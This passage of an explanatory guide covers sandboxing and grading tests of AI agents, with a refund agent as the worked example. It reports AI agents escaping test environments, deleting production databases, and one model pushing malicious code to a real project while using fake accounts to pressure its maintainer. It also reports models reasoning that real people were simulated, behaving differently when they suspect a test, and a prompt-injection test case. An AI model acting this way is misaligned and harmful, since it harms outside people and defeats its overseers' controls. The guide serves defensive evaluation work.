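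"Misconfiguration" is also a misleading word for what happened at Replit, because the shared database was how Replit's product worked at the time, not a wrong setting Lemkin had chosen. Replit had to change the product to fix it.

Even where the word fits, configuration mistakes are common and can go unnoticed for a long time. The January incident went undiscovered for about seven months. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic admits it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It has since asked outside testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation. When it reviewed its internal tests, it found other misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, although none had led to harm outside. A boundary can also fail without a configuration mistake. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken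 out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began its review because of that disclosure.

#### Prevention and limitation

The two sandboxes protect against different things, so neither is a good backup for the other. The fictional company in Anthropic's test could not make up for the open network. A closed network would not have protected Lemkin's records from a command sent to the database his app needed. A backup for either sandbox has to be another safeguard that covers the same action.

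For each incident, the table lists the configuration that would have prevented the harm and, separately, a second safeguard that could have limited it even with the original fault present.

| Incident | Better configuration would have prevented | A second safeguard could have limited |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | The loss of live records, if development had its own database | The damage from a destructive command, if Replit had required a person's approval outside the agent. The rollback did limit the loss. |
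| Anthropic | All four incidents, if the environments had been offline | How far each model got, if a monitor had stopped the run when the model reached an outside system |
| PocketOS | The deletion, if the agent had found no token that worked on production | The days without data, if the API had delayed deletions as the dashboard did |

A person or program monitoring the network could have helped a lot in the Anthropic tests, because each of the seven runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, leaving plenty of time to intervene. In the PocketOS case there were nine seconds to intervene, so a person watching the agent's screen would probably have been too late. The safeguard there had to be automatic or come from Railway.

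Anthropic later tested whether its existing safeguards would have caught the three incidents from the first review. One safeguard was the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each action a coding agent proposes and can block it. It would have blocked 66% of Claude Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's and only 7% of an internal research model's. Anthropic thinks the last figure may be low because that run looked like a normal exercise, which the classifier was instructed to allow.

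Adding safeguards to a test of dangerous abilities is generally difficult, because if a safeguard blocks everything that looks like an attack, the evaluator can't measure how well the model attacks the fictional target. Anthropic leaves the auto-mode classifier out of its cybersecurity tests for this reason. It has since built monitors designed specifically to detect attempts to leave the test environment, and reports that they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. That result is encouraging, but the test somewhat favoured the monitors because Anthropic already knew about the incidents when it built them.

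A second safeguard also adds much less if it can fail for the same reason as the one it backs up. Suppose a network rule fails in one run in 100, and a monitor misses one bad run in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both fail together in one run in 10,000. But one of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after a run, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

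In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It later described a configuration error that had exposed a second failure, in the models' behaviour, which its pre-release checks had missed. Closing the network would have protected the outside organisations, but it would not have made the models less likely to attack a real company they could reach.

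Crane's complaint about his backups concerns the same kind of shared failure. A backup should protect a company when somebody deletes its database, but at PocketOS one request deleted the database and made its backups unavailable. Copies that Railway stored elsewhere and that a customer's token could not delete would be a much better second safeguard.

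## What a passed test in a test-data sandbox shows

A shop with both sandboxes can run its refund agent on hundreds of made-up complaints without risk to anyone. If every run passes, what the shop can conclude depends first on how it graded the runs.

### Grading by final state

The simplest way to grade a run is to read the agent's last message, but that is only the agent's account of its own work. Suppose an agent is helping the customer who paid $80 for two lamps and received one. It requests a $40 refund and Stripe issues it, but Stripe's reply never reaches the agent. The agent requests the refund again, gets a reply, and tells the customer that she will receive $40 for the missing lamp. A grader who read only the conversation would pass this run, but the payment record contains two refunds, so the shop has paid $40 too much.

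Final-state grading looks at the records instead. The grader saves a copy of the test records before the run, saves another afterwards, and lists every difference. It then compares that list with the changes that should exist. If Δ is the set of changes the run made and E is the set it should have made, the run passes when Δ = E. The equation combines two conditions:

- E ⊆ Δ. Every change that should exist does exist.
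- Δ ⊆ E. Nothing else changed.

The duplicate refund meets the first condition but fails the second. A test that only checked for a $40 refund would pass the run.

The grader has to ignore differences that vary between runs, such as identifiers and times, and wait for late events, such as a failed refund. Some complaints have more than one good outcome. If the shop lets customers choose between a refund and a replacement lamp, the grader needs a separate E for each.

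A test that checks only the final records misses some failures. Reading data doesn't change the records, so an agent that looked up a stranger's address and put it in its reply would pass. An agent that refunded the right amount but told the customer the wrong amount would also pass. The shop therefore has to check the messages too, and the log of tool calls if the order of steps matters.

### τ-bench, AppWorld and ToolEmu

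Researchers have graded agents this way since at least 2024, when Yao, Shinn and colleagues at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, published *τ-bench*. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent gets a written policy and tools that read or change a database. The shop's database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

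When the conversation ends, the grader carries out the correct actions on a fresh copy of the database and checks that the result matches the database the agent left behind. It also checks that the agent told the customer any facts the task required. A run that fails either check scores zero. GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, succeeded in about 61% of the shop runs and 35% of the airline runs.

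Those scores are now out of date. *τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added telecoms tasks in which the customer has tools too. The agent can't change a setting on the customer's phone, so it has to talk the customer through it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 98% on the telecoms tasks and 89% on the shop tasks. A score of 98% leaves little room for the telecoms tasks to distinguish between strong models.

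*AppWorld* (Trivedi, Khot and colleagues, 2024) puts more weight on unwanted changes. It simulates nine everyday apps, including shopping, payments and email, with 457 operations and about 100 fictitious people. The agent writes code that calls the apps. Each of the 750 tasks has its own tests, which compare the databases before and after the agent acts. The agent fails if it causes "collateral damage", such as returning an item nobody asked it to return. Hand-written tests suit tasks with many correct solutions because they can accept any result with the right properties, rather than requiring one exact database. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 49% of the ordinary tasks and 30% of the harder ones.

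*ToolEmu* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write the tools' responses, which let the researchers try 36 sets of tools, many for high-stakes work, without building them. There is no database to compare, so another model judges whether the agent did something dangerous. Human reviewers checked the results for realism and concluded that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found would be real failures outside it, so about three in ten were false alarms. That error rate is tolerable in a search for problems, because a person can review each reported failure, but the emulation is a weak basis for passing an agent, since the model may write a successful response where the real tool would have failed.

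#### Errors in the grading

A benchmark can compare databases correctly and still reward the wrong behaviour. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, slightly better than GPT-4o. In many of those tasks the customer wants something the policy forbids, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one.

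The lamp shop's tests would have the same flaw if many of its made-up customers weren't entitled to refunds. The shop can detect this by first running the tests on an agent that does nothing. It can also pair each case where the agent should refuse with a nearly identical one where it should pay.

The grader can also fail a good answer. In one τ²-bench airline task, a customer wants to move a flight on a basic economy ticket, which the policy doesn't allow. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy allowed a cabin upgrade and that upgraded tickets could be moved, so it proposed upgrading the ticket and then moving the flight. It failed the task because the expected answer was a refusal. An airline might consider the proposal excellent service or a loophole, and nothing in the database shows which it is. A case like this in a shop's own tests shows that its refund policy is unclear.

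### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the grading is sound and the agent passes all 300 runs. Its failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure might not have come up. If the runs are independent and the agent fails each one with probability p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% when p is 1%, and smaller when p is higher, so 300 passes give 95% confidence that p is below about 1%.

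The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n) for n clean runs, which is close to 3/n when n is large:

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 1% limit on the failure rate may still be too high. A shop with 1,000 complaints a month could still make ten wrong refunds a month, and it would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to lower the limit to one wrong refund a month. A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

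The runs also have to be independent. If the shop writes 30 complaints and runs each ten times, it has 300 runs but only 30 complaints. If the agent handles a given complaint the same way every time, the repeat runs add no new information, and the limit should be calculated from 30 runs, which gives 9.5%. Similarly, if the shop keeps rewriting the agent's instructions until all 300 cases pass, it has fitted the instructions to those cases and needs new cases to measure the failure rate.

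#### A state that nobody seeded

The limit applies only to the mix of cases in the test. If case type i makes up a share wᵢ of the test and the agent fails on it with probability pᵢ, then the test measures

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ.

If nobody seeds any disputed payments, their share is zero. The agent could then fail on every disputed payment without affecting p, and 3,000 clean runs would be no more informative about how it handles them than 300.

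Suppose the agent always reacts to the `charge_disputed` refusal by refunding another of the customer's payments. If 2% of real complaints involve a disputed payment, the agent will get at least 2% of complaints wrong, twice the limit the shop calculated.

Copying the real mix of cases gives too few runs of rare states. If 2% of payments are disputed, 300 runs would include about six disputed payments, and six clean runs only limit the failure rate for that state to 39%. The shop would do better to test each important control state separately, with enough runs to give a useful limit for each, and then weight the results by how often each state occurs in production.

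### Eight runs in a row

If an agent succeeds in 95% of runs and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Its chance of handling 100 complaints in a row successfully is about 0.6%.

τ-bench reports a score of this kind, written pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. GPT-4o's pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%. That is poor, but far better than the 2% that its 61% average would imply if every task were equally hard. The agent must have handled some tasks consistently well and others badly.

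The lamp shop can use the same comparison to diagnose a problem. Here are three agents with the same 95% average:

- Each complaint succeeds 95% of the time. Pass^8 is 66%.
- Half the complaints always succeed and half succeed 90% of the time. Pass^8 is about 72%.
- One complaint in 20 always fails and the rest always succeed. Pass^8 is 95%.

The last agent is the easiest to fix because the shop can find the complaint it fails on and see what is different about that complaint. The first agent could fail on any complaint, so the shop would probably want a check outside the agent, such as a limit on the total refunded per order.

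To estimate pass^8, the shop has to run each complaint at least eight times, and preferably more. If the agent handles a complaint correctly in nine runs out of ten, there are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs, and nine of them leave out the failure. The estimate for that complaint is therefore 9/45, or 20%. Ten runs give a very rough estimate for one complaint, but the errors tend to cancel out over many complaints.

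### Where the test differs from production

Every gap in fidelity works like an unseeded state. The agent may be excellent or hopeless there, and the score is the same.

The duplicate refund, for example, depends on a lost reply. Replies in a sandbox usually arrive promptly, so the shop could run its missing-lamp test 300 times and never see what the agent does after a timeout. To find out, the shop has to cause a timeout by letting the sandbox record the refund and then discarding the reply. Discarding the request instead would test a different case, in which no refund has been made and a second attempt is correct. Both cases look the same to the agent, so it should check the payment before trying again.

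Rate limits vary with the type of sandbox. A simulated service on the shop's own machine normally has none, so an agent that looks up the same order 50 times will pass there but may get errors in production. Stripe's sandboxes allow fewer requests per second than live mode, so a heavy test may fail for a reason that wouldn't arise in production.

Invented complaints, like invented records, tend to be too tidy. They usually include an order number and describe one problem. A real customer may write from a different email address, attach a photograph instead of an explanation, or complain about a lamp bought from another shop. Past complaints from real customers, with the personal details removed, make better test cases than invented ones.

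Missing fraud checks can make a sandbox test harder or easier than production. The test is harder if the agent has to handle a refund for a suspicious purchase that production would have blocked. But production fraud checks can also hold an honest customer's payment for review, and an agent that never faced this in the sandbox may promise the customer money it can't send.

The person the agent deals with is the hardest part of a sandbox to copy. A language model playing a customer usually keeps to its script and gives up when the agent politely refuses. Real customers sometimes lie, threaten to call their bank, or return three days later with a different story. Once people learn that a shop's agent grants refunds easily, some will look for the wording that works best. A fixed set of test customers doesn't adapt like that, but the shop can ask its staff to spend a day trying to cheat the agent.

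### Agents that suspect a test

An agent can also notice these differences and change how it behaves. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI distinguish two suspicions that would distort a test in opposite directions. If an agent concludes its surroundings are simulated, it may do things it wouldn't do to real people, and the test will overestimate the danger. If it concludes someone is testing its conduct, it may behave unusually well, and the test will underestimate the danger.

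A July 2026 incident gave UK AISI an urgent reason to study this. The institute was testing how well seven models could attack a made-up computer network. Virtual machines separated the agents from its other systems, but the agents had live internet access. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that an agent acted against real targets outside the test in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to Claude Mythos 5, which was used in 43 of the 122.

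In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer caught the code. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), nobody was harmed. The model had described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

#### UK AISI's replays

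*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. On a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise and that the internet was real.

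The researchers restarted the model from each edited summary and let it work for up to 50 turns. Another model, with no internet access, wrote the tools' responses, so this was itself a simulation in the style of ToolEmu. In separate runs, they asked the model about the maintainer instead of letting it continue.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions. By the same calculation as before, this implies an attack rate of at least 89% under those conditions. When the summary also had a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

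Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question, though. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

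Interviewing an agent is a poor way to test it. A refund agent may correctly explain that it must not refund a disputed payment, then look for a way to do so in the middle of a long task. The shop therefore has to grade what the agent does to the records.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for its claim that the maintainer was simulated. It often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human developers keep one, and sometimes cited the 2026 date, which was correct. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues recorded, from any model, were given for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish the task, but they had no access to the training data to check.

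#### Anthropic's assessments

Anthropic reached similar conclusions in September about its own incidents, in which models attacked real organisations during tests that were supposed to be offline. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident in isolation and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the results as real after only about 1% of its actions.

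The company then replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading a malicious software package. With added signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it continued with actions outside the test in about 45% of runs either way. When one blunt line stated that the server was live on the public internet, the model never attempted the upload by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it.

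Reminders quickly lost their effect. A message stating that only the named systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. This suggests that a shop should test its agent on long conversations as well as short ones, with the refund rules stated only at the start.

An agent that knows its target is real can still act wrongly if it misunderstands what it is allowed to do there. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. Evidence that the company was real barely affected its behaviour, and it still interacted with the company's site in about two-thirds of replays. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays it only read the site. A direct instruction from the operator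 cut it to zero.

Anthropic's October assessment also replayed the UK AISI incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

Replays are limited evidence about those other models because each one starts partway through an attack by Mythos 5. Another model may continue or drop that attack for reasons that wouldn't arise in its own work.

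#### A hundred new scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues also created 100 simulated hacking exercises with a clear target to see how models behave in other situations. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts to reach that target. The researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and examined its reasoning when it didn't try.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it didn't |
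|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
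| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models at the bottom have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often if attacking were easier. Someone comparing only the final records would conclude that the two models are equally safe.

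All 300 of Opus 5.5's runs were clean. If the runs were independent, this result would put its attack rate below 1% for this mix of scenarios. But the runs covered only 100 scenarios, three times each, so the upper limit could be as high as 3%.

A model's measured failure rate depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, where the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs. In UK AISI's scenarios, the rates were 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The two groups counted somewhat different actions, but the difference is too large to treat either group's result as a model's general failure rate.

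The newer models may also have known that they were being tested. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that the exercise might be a test of its conduct. The newer Claude models considered this much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have made the newer models safer, while UK AISI can't rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the test.

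Anthropic has some evidence for its view, since more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept separate. But a model that recognises the first test may also recognise this one. Both explanations could be partly true, and the published results don't show how much each contributed.

A model's reasoning isn't a complete record of what it has noticed. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it said 45% of the time that it was a test of its conduct, but it had said so in its reasoning only 2% of the time.

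GPT-6 Astra was hard to assess for a different reason. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked in the simulation when it would not have attacked real people. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour as serious evidence even when a model says its surroundings are fake, because models sometimes say this about real surroundings too. They cite an OpenAI figure that models showed this suspicion in 0.76% of real traffic from its own staff's use of its agents.

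All of this evidence comes from hacking exercises, and nobody has shown that it applies to refunds. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The lamp shop should still look for signs that give its test away. Most records that Stripe returns in a sandbox have a `livemode` field set to false, and payments made with the usual test card show 4242 as the last four digits. The tool that passes results to the agent can leave out the field, and the shop can use a variety of cards and believable names. It can then run the same complaints with and without the signs. If the agent is more careful when the signs are present, the shop shouldn't rely on the runs that include them.

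### Realism without real access

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes "deliberately permissive conditions", with some safety filters switched off, as a way to learn what models can do, including whether criminals could use them for cyberattacks. The agents had live internet access, which, according to Business Standard, let them find their own tools as a real attacker would. In an offline test, a dangerous model might look weak only because it couldn't download a program that any criminal could get. Real services also respond in ways that a simulation's author didn't think of.

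One objection is that the maintainer hadn't agreed to take part. A test of whether an agent will do something harmful needs consent from the start, because the more useful the test is, the more likely it is to hurt someone. UK AISI now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Anthropic notes that internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

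Connecting an agent to real people also doesn't guarantee that it will behave as it would outside a test. In the July test, Mythos 5 had access to the real internet but still described the people on it as part of the exercise.

Evaluators can get much of the realism in other ways. For example, they can copy common hacking tools into a closed network so that the agent doesn't need to download them. Simulations can also be convincing. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built some that the tested models couldn't reliably distinguish from records of real use (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

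The lamp shop has even less reason to test on real payments. Stripe forbids developers to test in live mode with real card details, and a refund to a real customer can't be reset for the next run. The shop could make its test more realistic without involving a customer's money by using old complaints, deliberately losing some replies and having staff try to cheat the agent.

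## Using both before production: the refund agent worked through

The lamp shop's agent runs scripts and issues refunds, so it needs both kinds of sandbox. An agent that does only one of these may need only one kind.

A reporting agent that reads a sales file and draws charts runs code but doesn't call any outside service. It needs a compute sandbox, and a copy of the sales file is enough test data. OpenAI recommends its sandboxes for agents that handle files, run commands or resume earlier work. LangChain considers a sandbox necessary whenever an agent runs generated code, especially if untrusted text can influence what the agent does with private data.

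A hotel's booking assistant might have three fixed tools, which look up a reservation, change its date and cancel it. It can't run code, so the hotel needs a set of invented reservations more than an isolated machine. That changes if somebody adds a tool that runs scripts, so the hotel should reconsider whenever the list of tools grows.

### Octopus Deploy's objection

Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing applications, argues that the word "sandbox" has little meaning for many company agents, and that talk of sandboxes wrongly suggests AI agents need a special security layer. It distinguishes local agents, which people set up on their own computers and use for almost anything, from shared agents, which a company builds for one job and runs as a service. Most of a shared agent's tools are thin wrappers around existing services. They need the same protection as any web service,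 such as permissions, rate limits and firewalls, and hosting platforms already provide it.

The booking assistant doesn't need a compute sandbox for security. Its cancellation tool always runs the same code, written by the hotel's developers, so there is no unpredictable code to contain.

Octopus Deploy makes an exception for generated scripts, because administrators have to assume that a script could do anything. The refund agent falls under this exception because it writes a new script for every complaint, even though it is a shared agent with a narrow job. It is therefore more useful to ask whether an agent can run unreviewed code than whether it is local or shared.

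The argument also covers only the security sense of "sandbox". Permissions determine whether the booking assistant may cancel reservations, but not whether it will cancel the right one. To find that out safely, the hotel has to test the assistant on reservations that don't matter.

### Sealing the compute sandbox

In this test, the agent's scripts run in a compute sandbox with a masked copy of the orders and no network connection. The refund tool runs outside the sandbox, in the harness, and is the only program with a Stripe key. The agent can therefore send requests to Stripe through the tool while the sandbox stays offline.

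In August 2026, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. These don't apply to customers who use its safeguarded models, such as the lamp shop, but four of the practices make sense for almost any test of an agent. The first that applies here is that evaluators should verify the isolation before every evaluation.

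People can be wrong about their own network, as Anthropic and its partner were until the July review, and a setting can change between runs, for instance if a developer opens the network to install a library and forgets to close it.

The shop can check the seal with a short script that runs inside the sandbox and attempts several things that should fail:

- connect to a server that the shop owns, both by name and by numeric address
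- look up a domain name
- read a marked file outside the workspace, and write a new one there
- keep running past the time limit

If the shop uses its own server, it can check that server's log as well as the error inside the sandbox. The script should also confirm that it can read one order. Without this check, a sandbox too broken to open any file would look sealed.

Anthropic goes further and has evaluators use the model itself to look for weaknesses. The model examines the sandbox's configuration, then tries to escape, and is told to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second one. This is a reasonable precaution for models that may be very good at breaking into computers. The short script is probably enough for the lamp shop, unless the shop built its own sandbox.

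### Keeping live keys out

Next, the shop has to confirm that neither the sandbox nor the harness can reach a live key. It should search settings files, environment variables, old versions of the code and the masked orders for the Stripe prefixes `sk_live_`, `rk_live_` and `sk_org_`. A search for "live" alone might miss an `sk_org_` key, which belongs to an organisation and can work on several Stripe accounts at once. The shop should also search for keys to other services, since the token in the PocketOS deletion was for a hosting company.

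A text search won't find an encrypted key that the test machine can decrypt, but the shop can also check Stripe's logs of the requests made with each key. Stripe's *Best practices for managing secret API keys* recommends auditing these logs to make sure developers aren't using live keys where a sandbox key would do. After a test, the live keys' logs should contain no requests from the test machine. This check finds the problem only after a real refund, so the shop should also restrict every live key to the production server's address.

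It can then give the refund tool a test key, ideally a restricted one, which begins with `rk_test_`. According to Stripe's *Restricted API keys*, a developer sets each type of record to "None", "Read" or "Write", and every type starts at "None". The refund agent needs to create refunds and read payments and disputes, but it doesn't need to send payouts to a bank account.

Stripe suggests running the tests with the restricted key, checking its log for permission errors, and adding any missing permissions. With an agent, the shop should read the log even when the run succeeds, because the agent may have hit an error and worked around it. Stripe also suggests removing permissions that the tests never used, but this is safe only if the tests cover every case. If the shop forgot to seed a disputed payment, it might wrongly conclude from the log that the agent never needs to read disputes.

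### Seeding one order for each control state

Suppose lamps cost $40 each, the shop refunds only what is missing, and an employee must approve any refund above $100. For each case, a seeding script creates a payment in the Stripe sandbox and writes the payment's identifier into the masked order.

Some cases need more preparation. For the disputed order, the script can use the card 4000 0000 0000 2685, which Stripe provides for disputes over goods that never arrived. The dispute opens some time after the payment, so the script has to wait for it before starting the agent. For the order with an earlier partial refund, the script issues a $40 refund itself. The approval case needs a larger order, so it uses one for six lamps, four of which are missing.

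| Case | Expected action | Failure it can catch | Which sandbox catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two lamps is missing | One $40 refund | Refunding both lamps | Test-data |
| One lamp is missing, and Stripe's reply to the refund never arrives | Check the payment and find the refund | A second $40 refund | Test-data |
| Staff have already refunded the missing lamp | No refund; tell the customer about the earlier one | Paying for the same lamp twice | Test-data |
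| The customer has disputed the payment | No refund; pass the case to staff | Refunding a different payment instead | Test-data |
| The customer's bank has opened an inquiry | Pass the case to staff | A $40 refund that doesn't settle the inquiry | Test-data |
| Four of six lamps are missing | One $160 request, then wait for approval | Splitting it into two refunds of $80 | Test-data |
| The complaint hides a command to send out the order file | Handle the complaint and ignore the command | A script that tries to send the file | Compute |
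| The order file is damaged | Report the problem | A script that never stops, or overwrites files outside the workspace | Compute |

Stripe won't stop a duplicate partial refund while the total is within the original charge, so the refund tool has to. Wix's *About Preventing Unintended Refunds* lists out-of-date pages and retries after network errors as causes of these duplicates. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when a program repeats a request, so the service can recognise the repeat. The refund tool should build the key from the order and the missing item. If the model generates a new key for each attempt, the service will treat the attempts as separate refunds.

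The agent should leave the inquiry case to staff because it calls for a commercial decision. According to Stripe's *How disputes work*, a shop can settle an inquiry with satisfactory evidence or a full refund, but an inquiry into a partly refunded charge can still become a dispute. The customer could then dispute the full $80 after receiving $40. An $80 refund would end the matter, but the shop would be paying for a lamp she received. Fighting the dispute would also cost money, because outside Mexico Stripe generally keeps its fee for receiving a dispute even if the shop wins, and returns only the separate fee for contesting it.

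In the approval case, a grader that compares only totals would pass an agent that made two $80 refunds. They add up to the correct $160, but each is below the $100 limit, so neither would need approval. The grader has to check that the agent made a single request and that the request is still awaiting approval. If the sandbox doesn't apply the shop's approval rules, the refund tool can itself return Stripe's `approval_required` error for any request above $100.

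### Running the agent

#### Check that each case is solvable

Another of Anthropic's rules is to confirm that the task is solvable in principle. An agent that can't reach its target or finish its task often looks for another way, which may be outside the permitted scope. In one of the July incidents, Anthropic found that a model unable to reach its fictional target had scanned about 9,000 other targets online and broken into a real company's application.

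A refund agent could do something similar on a smaller scale. If an order's payment identifier is wrong, the agent might find another payment by the same customer and refund that. Before the run, a developer should therefore carry out the expected action for every case, using the agent's tools and key. This would also reveal missing tools. Three of the cases end with staff taking over or approving, and if the agent has no tool for passing a complaint to staff, it can't respond correctly when a payment is disputed.

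#### State the scope as instructions

Anthropic tells evaluators to state what is in and out of scope, and to phrase the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open. The July prompts set no limits on where the model could look, and their false statement about the network gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

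For the refund agent, a good instruction would be to refund only items missing from this customer's order. The prompt shouldn't include a statement that the payments are fake, because it might change the agent's behaviour during the test and would be false once the agent went live.

Anthropic thinks a clear scope would probably have kept its models off the internet in July. That may be right, but in its later replays, a reminder about scope lost much of its effect within a few turns. The instruction is worth including because it is easy to add, but the shop still needs the closed network.

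#### Monitor during the run

Evaluators should also give a monitor the scope of the exercise and use it to check the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the run goes outside the scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise, because a later review can only establish what damage the agent did. Network traffic is particularly useful because checking it doesn't require anyone to interpret a transcript. UK AISI discovered its own July incident when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems.

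In its internal cyber tests, Anthropic now runs a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before the tool carries it out. The shop could do the same with a few simple rules, since its agent's normal behaviour is much more predictable than an agent's behaviour in a hacking exercise.

The shop should treat mistakes differently depending on which sandbox contains them. If a script tries to open an outside connection, the monitor should end the run at once, because any gap in the compute sandbox's isolation could lead to real harm. If the agent refunds both lamps in the test-data sandbox, no money moves, so the run should continue to let the shop learn whether the agent notices its mistake and what it tells the customer.

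### Comparing the records and the logs

When the run ends and any late events have arrived, the shop compares the final orders and payments with the expected ones. It should also compare the refund tool's log with Stripe's log for the test key. Each refund request in Stripe's log should match one call to the tool. An extra request means some other program has the key.

Stripe's *Go-live checklist* recommends keeping both logs because Stripe can't record a request that never reached it. Comparing the logs also shows whether a timeout came from a lost request or a lost reply. If the request appears only in the shop's log, the customer still needs her refund.

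The sandbox's network log should show no successful connections, but the shop should also read the blocked attempts. Some will be harmless, such as a software library checking for updates. Others may show the agent obeying the hidden command in a complaint. In that case, the agent failed even though the compute sandbox blocked the connection, and the shop will want to know that before it gives the agent more access.

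### What changes at release

Stripe describes the switch from a sandbox to live mode as "mostly a matter of swapping your API keys". For an agent, the records and the permitted destinations also change. Each of the three needs its own check, because a mistake in one can go unnoticed when the others are correct.

The worst combination, a live key with test data, is easy to create by accident. A masked copy of production still contains the identifiers of real payments at first. If the shop connects a live key before replacing those identifiers, the agent will issue real refunds for made-up complaints. The opposite mistake, a test key with real orders, moves no money, but the agent may promise refunds that never arrive.

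#### The key

Stripe advises creating a new restricted key in live mode with the same permissions as the tested one. Somebody has to set these permissions again, so the shop should compare the two lists. It can then use the live key to try a read that should fail, such as listing payouts. If the read succeeds, it does little harm, whereas trying a payout could move money.

The developer should also tag the live key as an agent's key when creating it, so that Stripe's approval rules for agents apply. Stripe recommends replacing existing keys before launch, in case copies remain from development.

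#### The records

Nothing created in a sandbox exists in live mode. If the agent offers a discount coupon with its apology, the shop has to create the coupon again in live mode with the same identifier. The shop should also use a read-only key to check that the payment for each recent real order exists and matches the order's total. The sandbox test can't reveal mismatches between real payments and orders, because the seeding script created the test payments to match the test orders.

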